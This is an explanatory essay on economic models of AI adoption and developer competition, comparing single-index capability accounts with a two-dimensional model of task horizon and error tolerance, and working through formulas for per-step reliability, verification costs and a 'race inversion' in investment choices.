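# Can a single measure of AI capability predict which sectors adopt AI and where developers race?

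## Single-number accounts of AI capability and what they are used to predict

People who write about artificial intelligence often treat progress as movement along one line, where systems further along can take over more human work and newer systems are further along than older ones. In an early version of this view, *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) compared human skills to a landscape and growing computer power to a flood. The water covers lowlands such as arithmetic first, then foothills such as chess, and finally peaks such as hand-eye coordination and social interaction. A single number, the height of the water, determines which skills computers have not yet matched.

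Economists now use formal models in which one number describes how capable an AI system is, whatever the task. These are called single-index or scalar models. Their users infer from that number which work AI will take over next, and sometimes how hard AI developers will compete. The unsigned theory paper *The Task Frontier Race* (2026) gives the fullest version of a rival account, in which tasks differ in at least two ways: how long a chain of dependent steps they need, and how much error they tolerate. If so, a system can be good enough for one sector and useless in another for reasons that a single number doesn't capture. No published study appears to have tested the two accounts directly against each other on adoption or investment, so the evidence for both is indirect.

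### Two recent examples

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks whether AI systems that do AI research could set off a self-sustaining acceleration in AI progress. The answer depends partly on how fast the share of AI research that AI can do is growing. Nobody observes this share, because no full list of AI research tasks exists. Tadepalli instead describes each task by a single number, its length, measured as the time a human expert needs to do it. In this model, a system at technology level A can do every task up to length h(A), its time horizon, and no task longer than that. If F(T) is the fraction of all working hours spent on tasks no longer than T, the share AI can do is F(h(A)).

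To turn this into a pace of automation, Tadepalli assumes that long tasks follow a Pareto distribution, in which the work left above the threshold shrinks in proportion to h raised to the power −k. The baseline value of k, 1.31, comes from human completion times on 96 tasks in the test suite of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. With this value, each doubling of the horizon lets AI do about 60% of the work that was still human-only, since 1 − 2^(−1.31) is roughly 0.6. The estimate is loose, because Tadepalli's range for k runs from 0.52 to 1.87, which gives figures from 30% to 73%. METR's measured horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, so the baseline, taken literally, shrinks the human-only share by around nine-tenths in a year.

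The model covers only AI research. It also includes a separate measure, efficiency, which is the research output per unit of computing power on tasks AI already does. Efficiency affects how much work AI does, but the horizon alone determines which tasks AI can do. In that respect, the model is a clear example of a single index.

*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) uses a single index of AI capability to stress-test the whole economy. The worry is that firms replacing workers with AI could lower wages, and therefore consumer demand, enough to cause a contraction. In Chen's model, AI produces the same output, A, on every task it can do. A worker with skill h produces h × α(z) on task z, where α(z) is the human advantage at that task. AI can take over the task once A reaches the output of the least skilled worker, h_min × α(z).

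Because Chen lets A grow at a steady rate g, the crossing date follows directly:

t(z) = ln(h_min × α(z) / A₀) / g

where A₀ is the starting level of capability. A task at which people have twice the advantage crosses ln 2 / g years later, whether it belongs to accountancy or to nursing.

In Chen's model, firms take time to automate the tasks that AI can do. The fraction of automatable tasks they have automated follows an S-shaped curve over time and levels off at a ceiling. With 60% of tasks automatable in the long run and a ceiling of 80%, firms end up automating about 48% of all tasks. The curve depends only on time, so it slows automation in every sector without holding one back relative to another. Chen discusses how physical constraints, regulation or the need for trust may keep people in work in sectors such as construction, aviation and childcare, but the adoption curve has no term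 for these factors.

### How a threshold becomes an order of adoption

In both models, every task has a threshold, and firms can adopt AI for a task once the rising capability index passes that threshold. Firms therefore adopt AI for tasks in order of threshold, and a sector's position in that order depends on how much of its work has low thresholds. This implies the strong claims that a task with a high threshold never becomes feasible before one with a low threshold, and that the better of any two systems can do everything the worse one can.

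Several other models also rank tasks on a single scale and automate those below a threshold. In *Idempotent Equilibrium Analysis of Hybrid Workflow Allocation* (2025), machines do every task below a rising level of intricacy. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) represents an AI agent as a robot that picks all the apples up to a certain height. *GATE* (2025), a model of the world economy from the research group Epoch AI, automates tasks from simple to complex as "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grows. According to its limitations section, tasks might differ along several dimensions, such as manual against cognitive or routine against non-routine, and a more realistic automation process would make the model less simple.

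A single-index model with free thresholds can fit nearly any order of adoption after the fact. It becomes a forecast only when something other than adoption itself fixes the thresholds. Tadepalli's thresholds come from timed measurements made before anyone looks at who has adopted what, so the predicted order can turn out wrong. Chen's α(z) can in principle take any value, so if AI goes unused for some task for years, one can always conclude that the human advantage there was large.

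### What one number buys

Single-index models are appealing because they need few parameters. Tadepalli calculates a pace of automation from two figures, one for the spread of task lengths and one for the growth of the horizon.

A single measure also makes forecasting easy. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that proposed the time horizon, defines it as the length of task, measured by how long humans take, that a system completes at a chosen success rate. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) fits a straight line to the logarithm of that horizon against release dates and extends it to a working day, week, month and year (8, 40, 167 and 2,000 hours). The paper warns that the resulting dates hold only if the trend continues, and that they do not forecast when AI will replace products. A researcher at a leading AI company, interviewed for *AI Researchers'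 Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), reasoned similarly, assuming a doubling every four months and guessing that a 40-hour horizon was five doublings, or twenty months, away. With a trend like that, the researcher said, "you can put it on a calendar". Epoch AI recounts that the scenario *AI 2027* extrapolated the horizon to date the arrival of "superhuman coders", but objects that the underlying tests omit much of what research involves, such as coordinating five projects at once with no clear criterion of success.

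A single number is less clearly useful for comparing systems over time. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that existing measures, including the Epoch Capabilities Index, which condenses many test scores into one number, roughly preserve the ranking of systems but not the size of the gaps between them. The last fraction of a percent of reliability may be all that counts for an aircraft autopilot, while any success rate above zero might be transformative for scientific breakthroughs. The same ten-point gain in a score could therefore make no difference in one use and a large difference in another.

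This objection weakens predictions of when sectors will adopt AI more than predictions of the order in which they will. Stretching or compressing the scale, even unevenly, doesn't change the order in which tasks cross their thresholds, as long as the index and the thresholds change together. Predicting when they cross also requires the index to keep growing regularly, and a trend that is straight on one scale can curve on another.

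### The puzzle of coding and driving

A coding agent is a program, built on a language model, that writes and runs software with little human help. It can work on one problem for hours, and when it makes a mistake, it can run tests, read the error messages and try again, usually before anyone is harmed. A driving manoeuvre lasts only seconds, but a mistake during it can kill someone. If task length alone determined the order of adoption, we would expect AI to be adopted for driving before coding.

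Horizon is the length of the chain of dependent steps that a task requires. Rewriting a company's billing software has a long horizon because later work depends on earlier decisions. Checking five hundred unrelated invoices may take just as long, but its horizon is short because no invoice depends on the one before it. Researchers often approximate horizon by how long a task takes a skilled person, which works for the billing software but overstates the horizon of the invoice task.

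Error tolerance is how far people or machines can notice, retry, reverse or absorb mistakes in a task before those mistakes do lasting harm. *The Task Frontier Race* calls this forgiveness, and its inverse fragility. Product recommendation and setting a medical dose are both short tasks, but only the first tolerates error. Drug discovery has a long horizon and tolerates little error. Adding a test suite, a human reviewer or an undo button makes the same task more tolerant.

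In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Andrej Karpathy, who led self-driving work at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, described the gap between a successful demonstration and a finished product. Around 2014 he took a ride in an early Waymo car that went perfectly, and he thought the product was close. He now calls the years since a "march of nines", in which each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 90% to 99% or from 99% to 99.9%, takes about the same amount of work. His team at Tesla added perhaps two or three nines in five years.

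Karpathy thinks production software tolerates errors as poorly as driving does, because a mistake can expose millions of people's personal records. He makes an exception for casual programming, so a comparison between coding and driving means little unless it specifies the kind of coding. Patel suggested that much of the delay in self-driving came from working on basic perception and common sense, which newer models largely have from the start. Karpathy was unconvinced that they have so much of either, but on Patel's explanation, driving could have lagged for a reason other than its low error tolerance.

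### What counts as adoption, and what counts as racing

Adoption ranges from trial use to regular use in which a person checks every result, then to use in which a person steps in only when something goes wrong, and finally to unsupervised operation. Comparisons between sectors can easily mix these stages by accident. A firm whose programmers review everything an agent writes and a taxi company whose cars have no drivers have both adopted AI, but the taxi company requires far more of its system.

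A car with an empty driver's seat may still rely on people. Karpathy told Patel that remote staff support driverless cars, so companies have partly moved the person out of sight. He added that he did not know the specifics of Waymo's operation, so his remark is weak evidence about any one company, but it is a reason to check what "unsupervised" means in a given case.

Racing here means investment that a developer makes partly because a rival invests. If chips become cheaper and two companies both buy more, they are racing only if either would have bought fewer had the other held back. Racing need not follow the value of new capabilities. *The Task Frontier Race* points out that developers may keep spending to win customers from each other even when the next improvement adds little. In a single-index model, developers all compete to raise the same index, but when a system has two capabilities,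 they can also differ in which one they invest in.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

AI systems that score well on one test tend to score well on others, much as people do on intelligence tests, which favours a single index. But performance can vary enormously by subject. *Where is my ten minute AGI?* (Epoch AI, 2025) reports a calculation by Tamay Besiroglu that if researchers had measured time horizons on chess, computers of the early 1990s would have seemed ready for tasks that take people an hour or even a day.

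If every AI system improved at long tasks and at error-intolerant tasks in lockstep, one number would correctly predict the order of adoption even though the tasks required two distinct capabilities. Similarly, because a child's height and weight rise together, age alone can predict when the child will be tall enough for a fairground ride and when the child will be heavy enough to balance a suitcase on a seesaw. But extra meals help only with the weight requirement, and a single number would likewise mislead a developer who could choose which capability to improve.

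It is also unclear whether adoption follows capability. People still write their own emails even though AI systems can write them. Epoch AI's essay says this is partly because the system lacks information, such as whether you want the job on offer, what your calendar looks like or what you agreed in last week's conversation. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that a firm gains from an AI's output only if someone can also afford to verify it. Computing power makes the output cheaper, but verification depends on scarce human time and experience.

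Karpathy attributed the small size of driverless fleets in 2025 largely to cost, including the capital tied up in the cars and the expense of running them. To the extent he is right, the slow spread of driverless cars is weak evidence about whether capability has one dimension or two.

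## Theory of adoption: how task length and error tolerance set separate requirements

*The Task Frontier Race* offers an explanation of how AI could be ready for hours of programming before it is ready for a few seconds of driving. In its model, a task has a horizon, h, and a fragility, f. An AI system has a length capability, q_H, and a reliability capability, q_F. The probability that the system completes the task is

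p = G_H(q_H − h) × G_F(q_F − f)

G_H and G_F are rising curves that turn the gap between a capability and a requirement into a probability. The system almost always handles the task's length when q_H is far above h, and almost never does when q_H is far below it. G_F works the same way for fragility. The paper does not specify the curves' exact shape. If both were logistic, the S-shaped curve common in statistics, a system whose capabilities exactly matched both requirements would succeed on each half the time and complete the task a quarter of the time.

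The model multiplies the two terms because a system has to meet both requirements. Suppose a system has a 95% chance of handling a task's length but only a 10% chance of being reliable enough. It succeeds 9.5% of the time, and no improvement at long tasks can raise that above 10%. Increasing the reliability term to 50% would raise the success rate to 47.5%. If the model added or averaged the terms, strength in one capability could make up for weakness in the other.

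The model values a system by multiplying each task's success probability by the task's worth and adding up the results. A failure counts as zero no matter how much harm it does, so a crashed car counts the same as a program that won't compile. The model can account for that harm only through f, so the results depend heavily on where f comes from.

*The Task Frontier Race* shows no sign of peer review, and no signed or revised version seems to exist. Its website lists 78 passed mathematical checks, which can confirm the algebra but not the assumptions.

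### How reliable each step has to be

The paper derives f by treating a task as a chain of n steps that must all succeed. The system gets each attempt at a step right with probability π, which depends on q_F and on how hard the step is. If the system notices a mistake and can undo it, it may retry the step up to ℓ times. It then loses the step only if all 1 + ℓ attempts fail. If attempts are independent, that happens with probability (1 − π)^(1+ℓ), so the whole chain succeeds with probability

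[1 − (1 − π)^(1+ℓ)]^n

A user who tolerates failure in at most a fraction ε of tasks needs this to be at least 1 − ε. Taking the nth root shows that each step must succeed with probability (1 − ε)^(1/n), retries included. Solving for π gives the reliability that each attempt needs:

p* = 1 − {1 − (1 − ε)^(1/n)}^(1/(1+ℓ))

Fragility, f, is the level of q_F at which the system reaches p*. Here are some values of the formula:

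| Steps | Tolerated failure | Retries per step | Reliability needed per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 0 | 99.95% |
| 100 | 5% | 1 | 97.7% |
| 100 | 5% | 2 | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 2 | 96.3% |
| 1 | one in a million | 0 | 99.9999% |
| 1 | one in a million | 2 | 99% |

A short task can require higher reliability per step than a long one. A single step with a one-in-a-million error tolerance and no retries needs the same per-step reliability as a chain of about 51,000 steps with a 5% tolerance for the whole chain.

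Retries lower the required reliability far more than moderate changes in tolerance do. If the user of the 100-step task accepts 20% failure instead of 5%, the required per-step reliability drops only from 99.95% to 99.78%. Keeping the 5% limit but allowing one retry per step lowers it to 97.7%. Two retries would bring the one-in-a-million task within reach of a system that is right 99% of the time, but a driver can't undo a collision and try again.

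### Where tasks fall, and what moves them

*The Task Frontier Race* sorts tasks relative to what AI can do at present:

| | Tolerates error | Tolerates little error |
|---|---|---|
| **Short horizon** | Product recommendation, advertising copy, search help | Driving manoeuvres, medical dosing, payments control |
| **Long horizon** | Coding, debugging, data analysis, research assistance | Drug discovery, critical infrastructure, autonomous organisations |

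The paper places these tasks by judgement and doesn't measure h or f for any of them. Each task's place also depends on how one divides the work. A driving manoeuvre is short, but a trip might contain a thousand of them, and a crash in any one ruins the trip. If the acceptable failure rate is one trip in a million, each manoeuvre can fail only about once in a billion. Yet a trip isn't long in the way that a software project is, because a lane change rarely depends on the one ten minutes earlier. The formula uses n for both the number of chances to fail and the depth of dependence between steps, but driving has many chances to fail and little dependence.

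Safeguards move a task within the table in different ways. Tests and rollback, which restores an earlier version, together raise ℓ. Neither achieves much alone, since a test that detects a deleted database doesn't restore the data, and people don't roll back a change unless they know something is wrong. Human review catches errors before they do harm. For example, a pharmacist who checks an AI's suggested dose can reject a wrong one before the patient takes it. Staged release, in which a company first gives a new version to a small share of users, limits the damage from any one error and so raises the tolerated failure rate, ε, in the formula.

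"Coding" and "medicine" are therefore too broad to have a single place in the table. Even one run of an agent can include both reversible and irreversible steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a 22-minute run of 98 actions in which only two changed anything outside the agent's workspace. One renamed an account, and the other sent a message to the wrong person. Someone can change the account name back, but the recipient already has the message.

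### Unnoticed and repeated errors

The 92% figure for the 100-step task assumes that the system detects every mistake. If it detects only nine in ten, its chance of completing the task with the same two retries falls from 95% to around 40%, and even unlimited retries would raise that only to 42%. To get back to 95%, the system would have to be right about 99.5% of the time on each attempt, so missing one mistake in ten removes most of the benefit of retrying.

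Retries also help less when attempts fail for the same reason. A system that misreads a specification will probably misread it the same way on the next attempt. Suppose the system notices every error, but one in ten of its first-attempt failures comes from a misunderstanding that it repeats on every retry. Its chance of completing the task is then about 43%.

Checkers in real products can miss most errors. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, evaluated an AI business analyst sold by his own company, Leni. On 400 spreadsheet tasks, the product recalculated each workbook with separate software and had a small model compare the values with the instructions. This process caught about 20% of the faulty workbooks and repaired about three-quarters of those, rescuing six tasks. In a preliminary run where the model that had written the workbooks also checked them, only two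 tasks were rescued. The counts are tiny and come from a vendor, but errors would be harder to catch if the checker shared the blind spots of the model that made them.

Checking can even lower reliability. In Dastidar's model of the loop, a checker helps only if it repairs more errors than it creates by wrongly flagging correct steps and spoiling them. If a system gets 99.95% of steps right and its checker repairs 15% of the errors, spoiling more than about one correct step in 13,000 would make the system less reliable. Dastidar saw no such damage in the spreadsheet test, but this risk matters more as systems improve, because fewer errors remain to repair.

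These separate requirements matter little for work where an error only adds time. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), a worker keeps prompting the AI and checking its output until the result is right. One number, α, describes the AI's quality, and its chance of success on a step of difficulty d is α^d. If the AI does ten steps in a row at 90% each and the worker checks only the end result, the cycle takes about three attempts on average. This is a sensible model of drafting a report, but not of giving a patient a drug, because the worker can't repeat that step until it goes well.

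### Paying for checks

In the success equation, the chance of noticing an error is a property of the task. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) instead makes it depend on how much effort the worker chooses to spend checking. A worwho makes no effort catches nothing, and more effort catches more. Under the common assumption that each unit of effort catches the same share of the remaining errors, catching 99% of errors takes twice the effort of catching 90%. A busy worker may reasonably stop well short of 99%, in which case the same task tolerates less error than it would if a careful colleague were checking.

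*Some Simple Economics of AGI* builds a theory of adoption around the cost of checking. Firms automate a task when running the AI costs less than a person's wage. Whether anyone can afford to verify the output depends on a separate cost:

c_H = w × t / S

Here w is the wage of an expert checker, S is the checker's experience, and t is the feedback latency, the time before the outcome shows whether the work was right. A compiler reports an error within milliseconds, while a bad venture capital investment may take years to be recognized as bad. Experience shortens the wait because an expert can often foresee the outcome, but experts also charge more.

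Computing power doesn't appear in the formula for c_H, so as AI improves, there are more tasks that machines can do cheaply but that are too expensive to check. In *The Task Frontier Race*, by contrast, making a model more reliable directly allows it to do fragile work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* also predicts that firms will often use AI for tasks that are too expensive to check, because they keep the gains while others bear much of the risk. If so, AI could spread early where the success equation gives it a low chance of success.

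The accounts also seem to conflict on driving. A crash is obvious at once, so judging by feedback latency alone, driving should be easy to verify. In the two-dimensional account, driving is fragile because detecting a crash does not undo it. Feedback latency measures how long errors stay hidden, which matters a lot for investment decisions or drug development, but it does not measure whether they can be reversed.

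The analysis so far assumes that users have some idea of how reliable AI is on their task. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes users who lack that knowledge. A firm that makes an AI tool the default for its staff has to go by the tool's average performance across tasks, so it may adopt the tool for work the tool does badly or reject it for work the tool does well. Adoption would then follow h and f much less closely than the success equation suggests.

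### What accuracy costs

A firm can also deal with errors by paying for a more accurate system. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, model how much accuracy a firm should buy. They build on Svanberg and colleagues (2024), who, they report, found steady diminishing returns when developers adapt image-recognition systems to new tasks. A firm can reach good accuracy cheaply but pay orders of magnitude more to get from there to near-perfect accuracy.

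Suppose a task costs a firm $100,000 a year in wages, and 40% of the time goes to visual work that AI could in principle do. A system that takes over 80% of the visual work saves $32,000 a year. A system accurate enough to take over all of it saves another $8,000. If the extra accuracy costs more than that, the firm should automate only part of the visual work and keep people for the rest.

Li and colleagues applied the model to 420 vision tasks, using a survey of 3,778 workers and other experts to set the accuracy each task requires. They estimate that a firm acting alone would find it worthwhile to automate work that accounts for about 11% of the pay for such tasks, mostly through partial automation. They did not check this estimate against what firms have done, and it leaves out any gain from AI that performs better than people.

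Unlike the success equation, this model accounts for scale. If one supplier can sell the same system to every firm that does a task, it can spread the cost of accuracy over all of them, which makes much more automation worthwhile. So of two tasks with the same horizon and error tolerance, the more common one should be automated first. Driving is extremely common, which should help pay for the extra accuracy it needs, but a rare kind of medical scan would not have this advantage.

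The lag in error-intolerant sectors also depends on how quickly the work needed for each extra nine of reliability grows. In Karpathy's "march of nines", that work stays roughly constant. Diminishing returns of the kind Li and colleagues describe can make each nine much harder than the last. If errors fell with the square root of the training data, each extra nine would need a hundred times as much data. An error-intolerant sector would lag by some years under the first pattern, but under the second it might wait until someone finds a different method.

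### Whether AI's strengths fit the worker

In the account of Koren, Bárány and Wohak (2026), in *The Directions of Technical Change*, two people in the same occupation can sensibly make different choices about the same tool. An AI tool produces a fixed mix of tasks, and using it takes up supervision time that the worker could have spent working alone. The tool's capability, χ, is how much it produces per unit of that time. The worker adopts it if

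χ × cos φ > ϱ

where ϱ is the value of what the worker could produce alone in the same time. The angle φ measures how far the tool's mix is from the worker's shadow prices, meaning what a little more of each task would be worth to that worker. These are high for tasks that the job needs and the worker finds slow. A programmer who codes quickly but struggles with documentation may gain more from a tool that writes documentation, even if coding fills most of the day. At an angle of 60 degrees, a tool has to be twice as productive as a perfectly matched one to be worth using.

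In this model, a small improvement in capability can greatly widen the range of tools worth using. When capability is 1% above the minimum at which any tool is worth using, the worker adopts tools whose mix is within about 8 degrees of the ideal. At 10% above the minimum, the range is about 25 degrees. Adoption could therefore take off suddenly without any change in how well tasks tolerate error. The worker hands over all the work only above a second, higher threshold, and shares it with AI between the two. If the tool's mix lacks something the job requires, the worker never hands over everything, however capable the tool becomes.

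The success equation gives everyone who uses the same system on the same task the same chance of success, so it cannot explain such differences between workers. Koren and colleagues' model, however, has no term for harm. Mistakes matter only to the extent that they make supervision take longer, so the model gives no reason for adoption to lag in a dangerous task that is quick to supervise. Their account seems best suited to explaining variation within office work, and the two-dimensional account to explaining the contrast between office work and driving.

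Task length and error tolerance may not be enough to predict adoption. *Capability Thresholds and Manufacturing Topology* (Fang, Tao and Li, 2026) uses four dimensions for factory robots: dexterity, adaptability to new tasks, reliability, and the combination of touch and vision. Reliability compounds along a production line much as it does in the formula for p*. With 50 stations that each work 99% of the time, a full cycle runs without a failure only about 60% of the time, and at 99.9% it does so 95% of the time. But the paper's main example is clothing, which it points out has long required human hands because fabric bends and stretches. Task length and error tolerance would both predict early automation there, since sewing a seam is a short task and a spoiled shirt is cheap.

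*The Task Frontier Race* could accommodate this, because π depends on how hard each step is, and sewing steps may be hard for robots. But unless someone measures step difficulty beforehand, it can explain any delay, just as the human advantage can in Chen's model.

### Is length a separate requirement?

Task length enters the model in *The Task Frontier Race* twice. It sets the horizon, h = log n, and it also raises f, because a longer chain needs more reliable steps. The paper argues that this is not double counting, because h covers coordinating a long task and f covers getting each step right. However, the derivation of p* produces only the reliability requirement, and the coordination requirement is an added assumption.

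Without that assumption, each task has a single threshold, f, which combines its length, retries, tolerated failure and step difficulty. One capability, q_F, then determines which tasks AI can do. AI could still become able to code before it can drive, because coding allows retries and driving doesn't. So the contrast between coding and driving is a good reason to include error tolerance in the thresholds, but it doesn't by itself require a second capability.

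*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) relates the length of real work tasks to whether workers say they would accept an AI's response without edits. In the simplest version of the theory behind it, fatal errors arrive at a constant rate, C, and a task of length T succeeds with probability exp(−C × T). A system with a 50% time horizon of ten hours would then have an 80% time horizon of a little over three hours, and it would be 99.9% reliable only on tasks shorter than about 52 seconds. Because C determines all of these figures, improving at long tasks and becoming more reliable would be the same thing, and task length would not need a separate requirement. The paper also allows the error rate to change with length and success to differ between kinds of work.

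If errors become more frequent as a task goes on, a constant error rate per step can't fully explain the failures. The system might, for example, be losing track of its earlier decisions. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) tests for a rising error rate by comparing repeated runs of the same tasks. On an older version of METR's test suite, its main analysis rejects a constant or falling error rate for all five leading models. On the newer version, it does so for three of the five models it could analyse, and for none when it uses only tasks that people have been timed on. Even the positive results need a further assumption before they apply to what happens within a single task. They lend some support to a separate limit on task length, though the same pattern would appear if the later parts of tasks were harder.

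Observed run length is an unreliable guide to how task length affects failure, because errors themselves make runs longer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty. Anyone who measured horizon by run length would therefore find that longer tasks go wrong more often, even if length itself caused no difficulty.

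## Theory of racing: why developers may invest in different things for different sectors

If coding mostly needs AI that can work for longer, and driving mostly needs AI that makes fewer mistakes, a developer's best investment depends on which sector it hopes to sell to. In most models of racing, developers compete to raise a single quantity, so the models leave out this choice and mainly explain how hard each developer tries.

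### Racing along one dimension

*Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2001) describes an economy in which two firms compete in each industry. Each innovation cuts a firm's costs by a fixed proportion, so the state of the race is one number, how many steps apart the firms are. A firm that is behind must catch up before it can take the lead.

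Firms invest according to how much the next innovation would add to their profits, now and later. Suppose customers always buy from the cheaper firm and each innovation cuts costs by about 12%, as in the paper's benchmark case. Two firms with equal costs earn no profit. A firm that moves one step ahead earns about 12% of the industry's revenue, but a firm already five steps ahead would gain only about 6% from a sixth. Firms with equal costs therefore invest more than leaders do. A follower gains no profit by catching up, but it still invests for the chance to lead later.

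In Aghion and colleagues' model, tougher competition usually speeds up innovation, because firms with equally good technology try harder to escape the competition by getting ahead. Imitation makes a lead less valuable, since the lead won't last, but it also brings more firms level with each other. A little imitation usually speeds up innovation, but a lot almost stops it. Applied to AI, the model predicts that developers will invest most when their systems are about equally good. It doesn't explain why they would invest in different things.

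*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams can get ahead by neglecting safety. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds powerful AI first, and its project ends in disaster with probability 1 − s.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Lowering s by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, where e measures how much the team would mind a rival's success. But lower safety also costs the team ε/n in expected disasters, where n is the number of teams, because each team wins 1/n of the time. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

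s = μ / (e × n)

or full safety if that is more than 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose s = 0.5 and five teams choose s = 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. If the teams know each other's capabilities, the winner can afford only as much safety as its lead over the second-best team allows. The chance of disaster with two teams is then 67%.

The teams in the model differ in both capability and safety, but who wins depends only on each team's capability minus its safety. Teams also can't invest in capability, so the model predicts how much caution they will give up in a race, but not what they will invest in.

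Recent models of AI races add detail but mostly still treat capability as one dimension. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), each company chooses what share of its computing power to spend on capability research. If every company published its findings at once, all would work from the same frontier and slow to the pace they would have chosen together. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) gives each model provider one stock of general capability, which covers reasoning, coding and language. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) traces such models back to older theories of research races, in which firms watch each other's progress and those that fall behind may become discouraged.

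### What a small improvement is worth

Developers in *The Task Frontier Race* have to decide which of two capabilities to improve. The answer depends on the boundary values, B_H and B_F, which are the economic values in a given sector of a small gain in length capability and in reliability capability. For length, the boundary value adds up the following over all the sector's tasks:

a × g_H(q_H − h) × G_F(q_F − f)

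Here a is the value of the task, and G_F is the system's chance of being reliable enough, as in the success equation. The slope of G_H, g_H, is how much a small gain in length capability raises the chance of handling the task's length. B_F is the corresponding sum of a × G_H(q_H − h) × g_F(q_F − f).

A task adds a lot to B_H if the system is close to handling its length and is already reliable enough. It adds little if the system would be too unreliable anyway. If both curves are logistic, the ratio for a single task simplifies to

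B_H / B_F = (1 − G_H) / (1 − G_F)

which is the chance of falling short on length divided by the chance of falling short on reliability. For a programming task where these chances are 50% and 5%, a small gain in length capability is worth ten times as much as an equal gain in reliability.

### The race reversal

Suppose a developer can afford one of two equally costly projects. Project y adds more length capability, and project z adds more reliability. If y adds d_yH to length capability and d_yF to reliability, its value in a sector is approximately

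B_H × d_yH + B_F × d_yF

The value of z has the same form. Project y is worth more when its advantage in length outweighs its disadvantage in reliability:

B_H × (d_yH − d_zH) > B_F × (d_zF − d_yF)

Dividing both sides gives the rule

B_H / B_F > (d_zF − d_yF) / (d_yH − d_zH)

The left side depends on the sector, while the right side depends only on the projects. If two sectors fall on opposite sides of the cutoff, y is the better investment in one and z in the other. *The Task Frontier Race* calls this race inversion.

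In an invented example, project y adds 0.6 to length capability and 0.1 to reliability, while z adds 0.2 and 0.4. The cutoff is (0.4 − 0.1) / (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.75.

| Invented sector | B_H | B_F | B_H / B_F | Value of y | Value of z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like coding | 8 | 4 | 2 | 5.2 | 3.2 |
| Like driving | 2 | 8 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 3.6 |

A developer that sells only to the coding-like sector should choose y, and one that sells only to the driving-like sector should choose z. But a developer that sells the same system to both would compare the totals, 7.2 for y and 6.8 for z, and choose y. The reversal between sectors would therefore be easiest to see among specialised developers, or in projects that improve a system for only one sector. It could fail to show up in the budget of a company that trains one model for everyone.

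The better project in a sector can also change over time. In the programming task above, suppose the chance of falling short on length drops from 50% to 3%, while the chance of falling short on reliability stays at 5%. The ratio falls from 10 to 0.6, below the cutoff, so z becomes the better investment. The theory's prediction for coding therefore depends on how good coding systems already are.

The rule is exact only for very small gains. Larger gains in the two capabilities can reinforce each other, because a system has to meet both requirements. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of meeting each requirement, and a developer could fund a separate project to raise each chance to 73%. Either project alone raises the success rate from 25% to about 37%. Both together raise it to 53%, a gain about 5 percentage points larger than the sum of the separate gains. For tasks that are both long and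 intolerant of error, such as drug discovery, a developer may do best to fund both.

*The Task Frontier Race* expects search and software tools mainly to let a system do longer tasks, and better base models and checking mainly to make it more reliable. Checking is part of agent-system investment, so the reversal doesn't simply mean that developers buy tools for coding and train models for driving. A company that sells to hospitals might get more reliability from better monitoring than from a larger model. Spending records that only divide investment into base models and agent systems could therefore miss a reversal.

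### Why a single index gives one ranking

In a single-index model, each project raises the same capability index. If y raises it by γ_y and z by γ_z, the difference between their values in a sector is approximately

B × (γ_y − γ_z)

where B is what a small rise in the index is worth there. B can be much larger in one sector than in another, but it is never negative, so the project that raises the index more is at least as good everywhere. This holds for large gains too, since a higher index never makes a system worse at anything.

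A single-index model can produce a reversal if a project's gain varies by sector. For example, y might raise the index by 0.5 for coding but only 0.2 for driving, while z raises it by 0.4 for both, so y ranks higher for coding and z for driving. *The Task Frontier Race* argues that this reintroduces the missing second dimension under another name. As with adoption thresholds, the criticism applies mainly when the modeller picks the gains after the fact. Freely chosen boundary values have the same weakness.

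The condition that the projects cost the same is important because, without it, developers may choose different projects for different sectors even if there is only one kind of capability. Suppose y raises a single index by 0.5 and costs 3, while z raises it by 0.4 and costs 2. In a more valuable sector, where B is 20, y is worth 7 after costs and z is worth 6, so developers choose y, the more expensive project. In a less valuable sector, where B is 8, y is worth 1 and z is worth 1.2, so they choose z. We can therefore learn little about the number of dimensions from seeing developers choose different projects for different sectors, unless we take costs into account.

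Two dimensions don't guarantee a reversal either. If y adds 0.6 to length and 0.5 to reliability, while z still adds 0.2 and 0.4, y is worth more in every sector, whatever the boundary values. A better base model might be like y. If a dollar spent on training improved both capabilities more than a dollar spent on tools or checking, developers would favour training for every sector, and a single index would predict their choice.

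### Winning a rival's customers

A developer also profits when it wins customers from a rival. Suppose an improvement raises the total value of what its system can do from 100 to 101, and its market share from 50% to 55%. The developer's revenue rises by 5.55, of which 5 comes from gaining a larger share of the original 100.

This motive can change which project a developer prefers. In *The Task Frontier Race*, market share depends on how appealing a system is compared with its rival. Customers give length capability a weight of β_H and reliability a weight of β_F. Rearranging the paper's formula shows that competition for customers adds to each boundary value, so a developer prefers the length-oriented project when

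(B_H + k × β_H) / (B_F + k × β_F) > (d_zF − d_yF) / (d_yH − d_zH)

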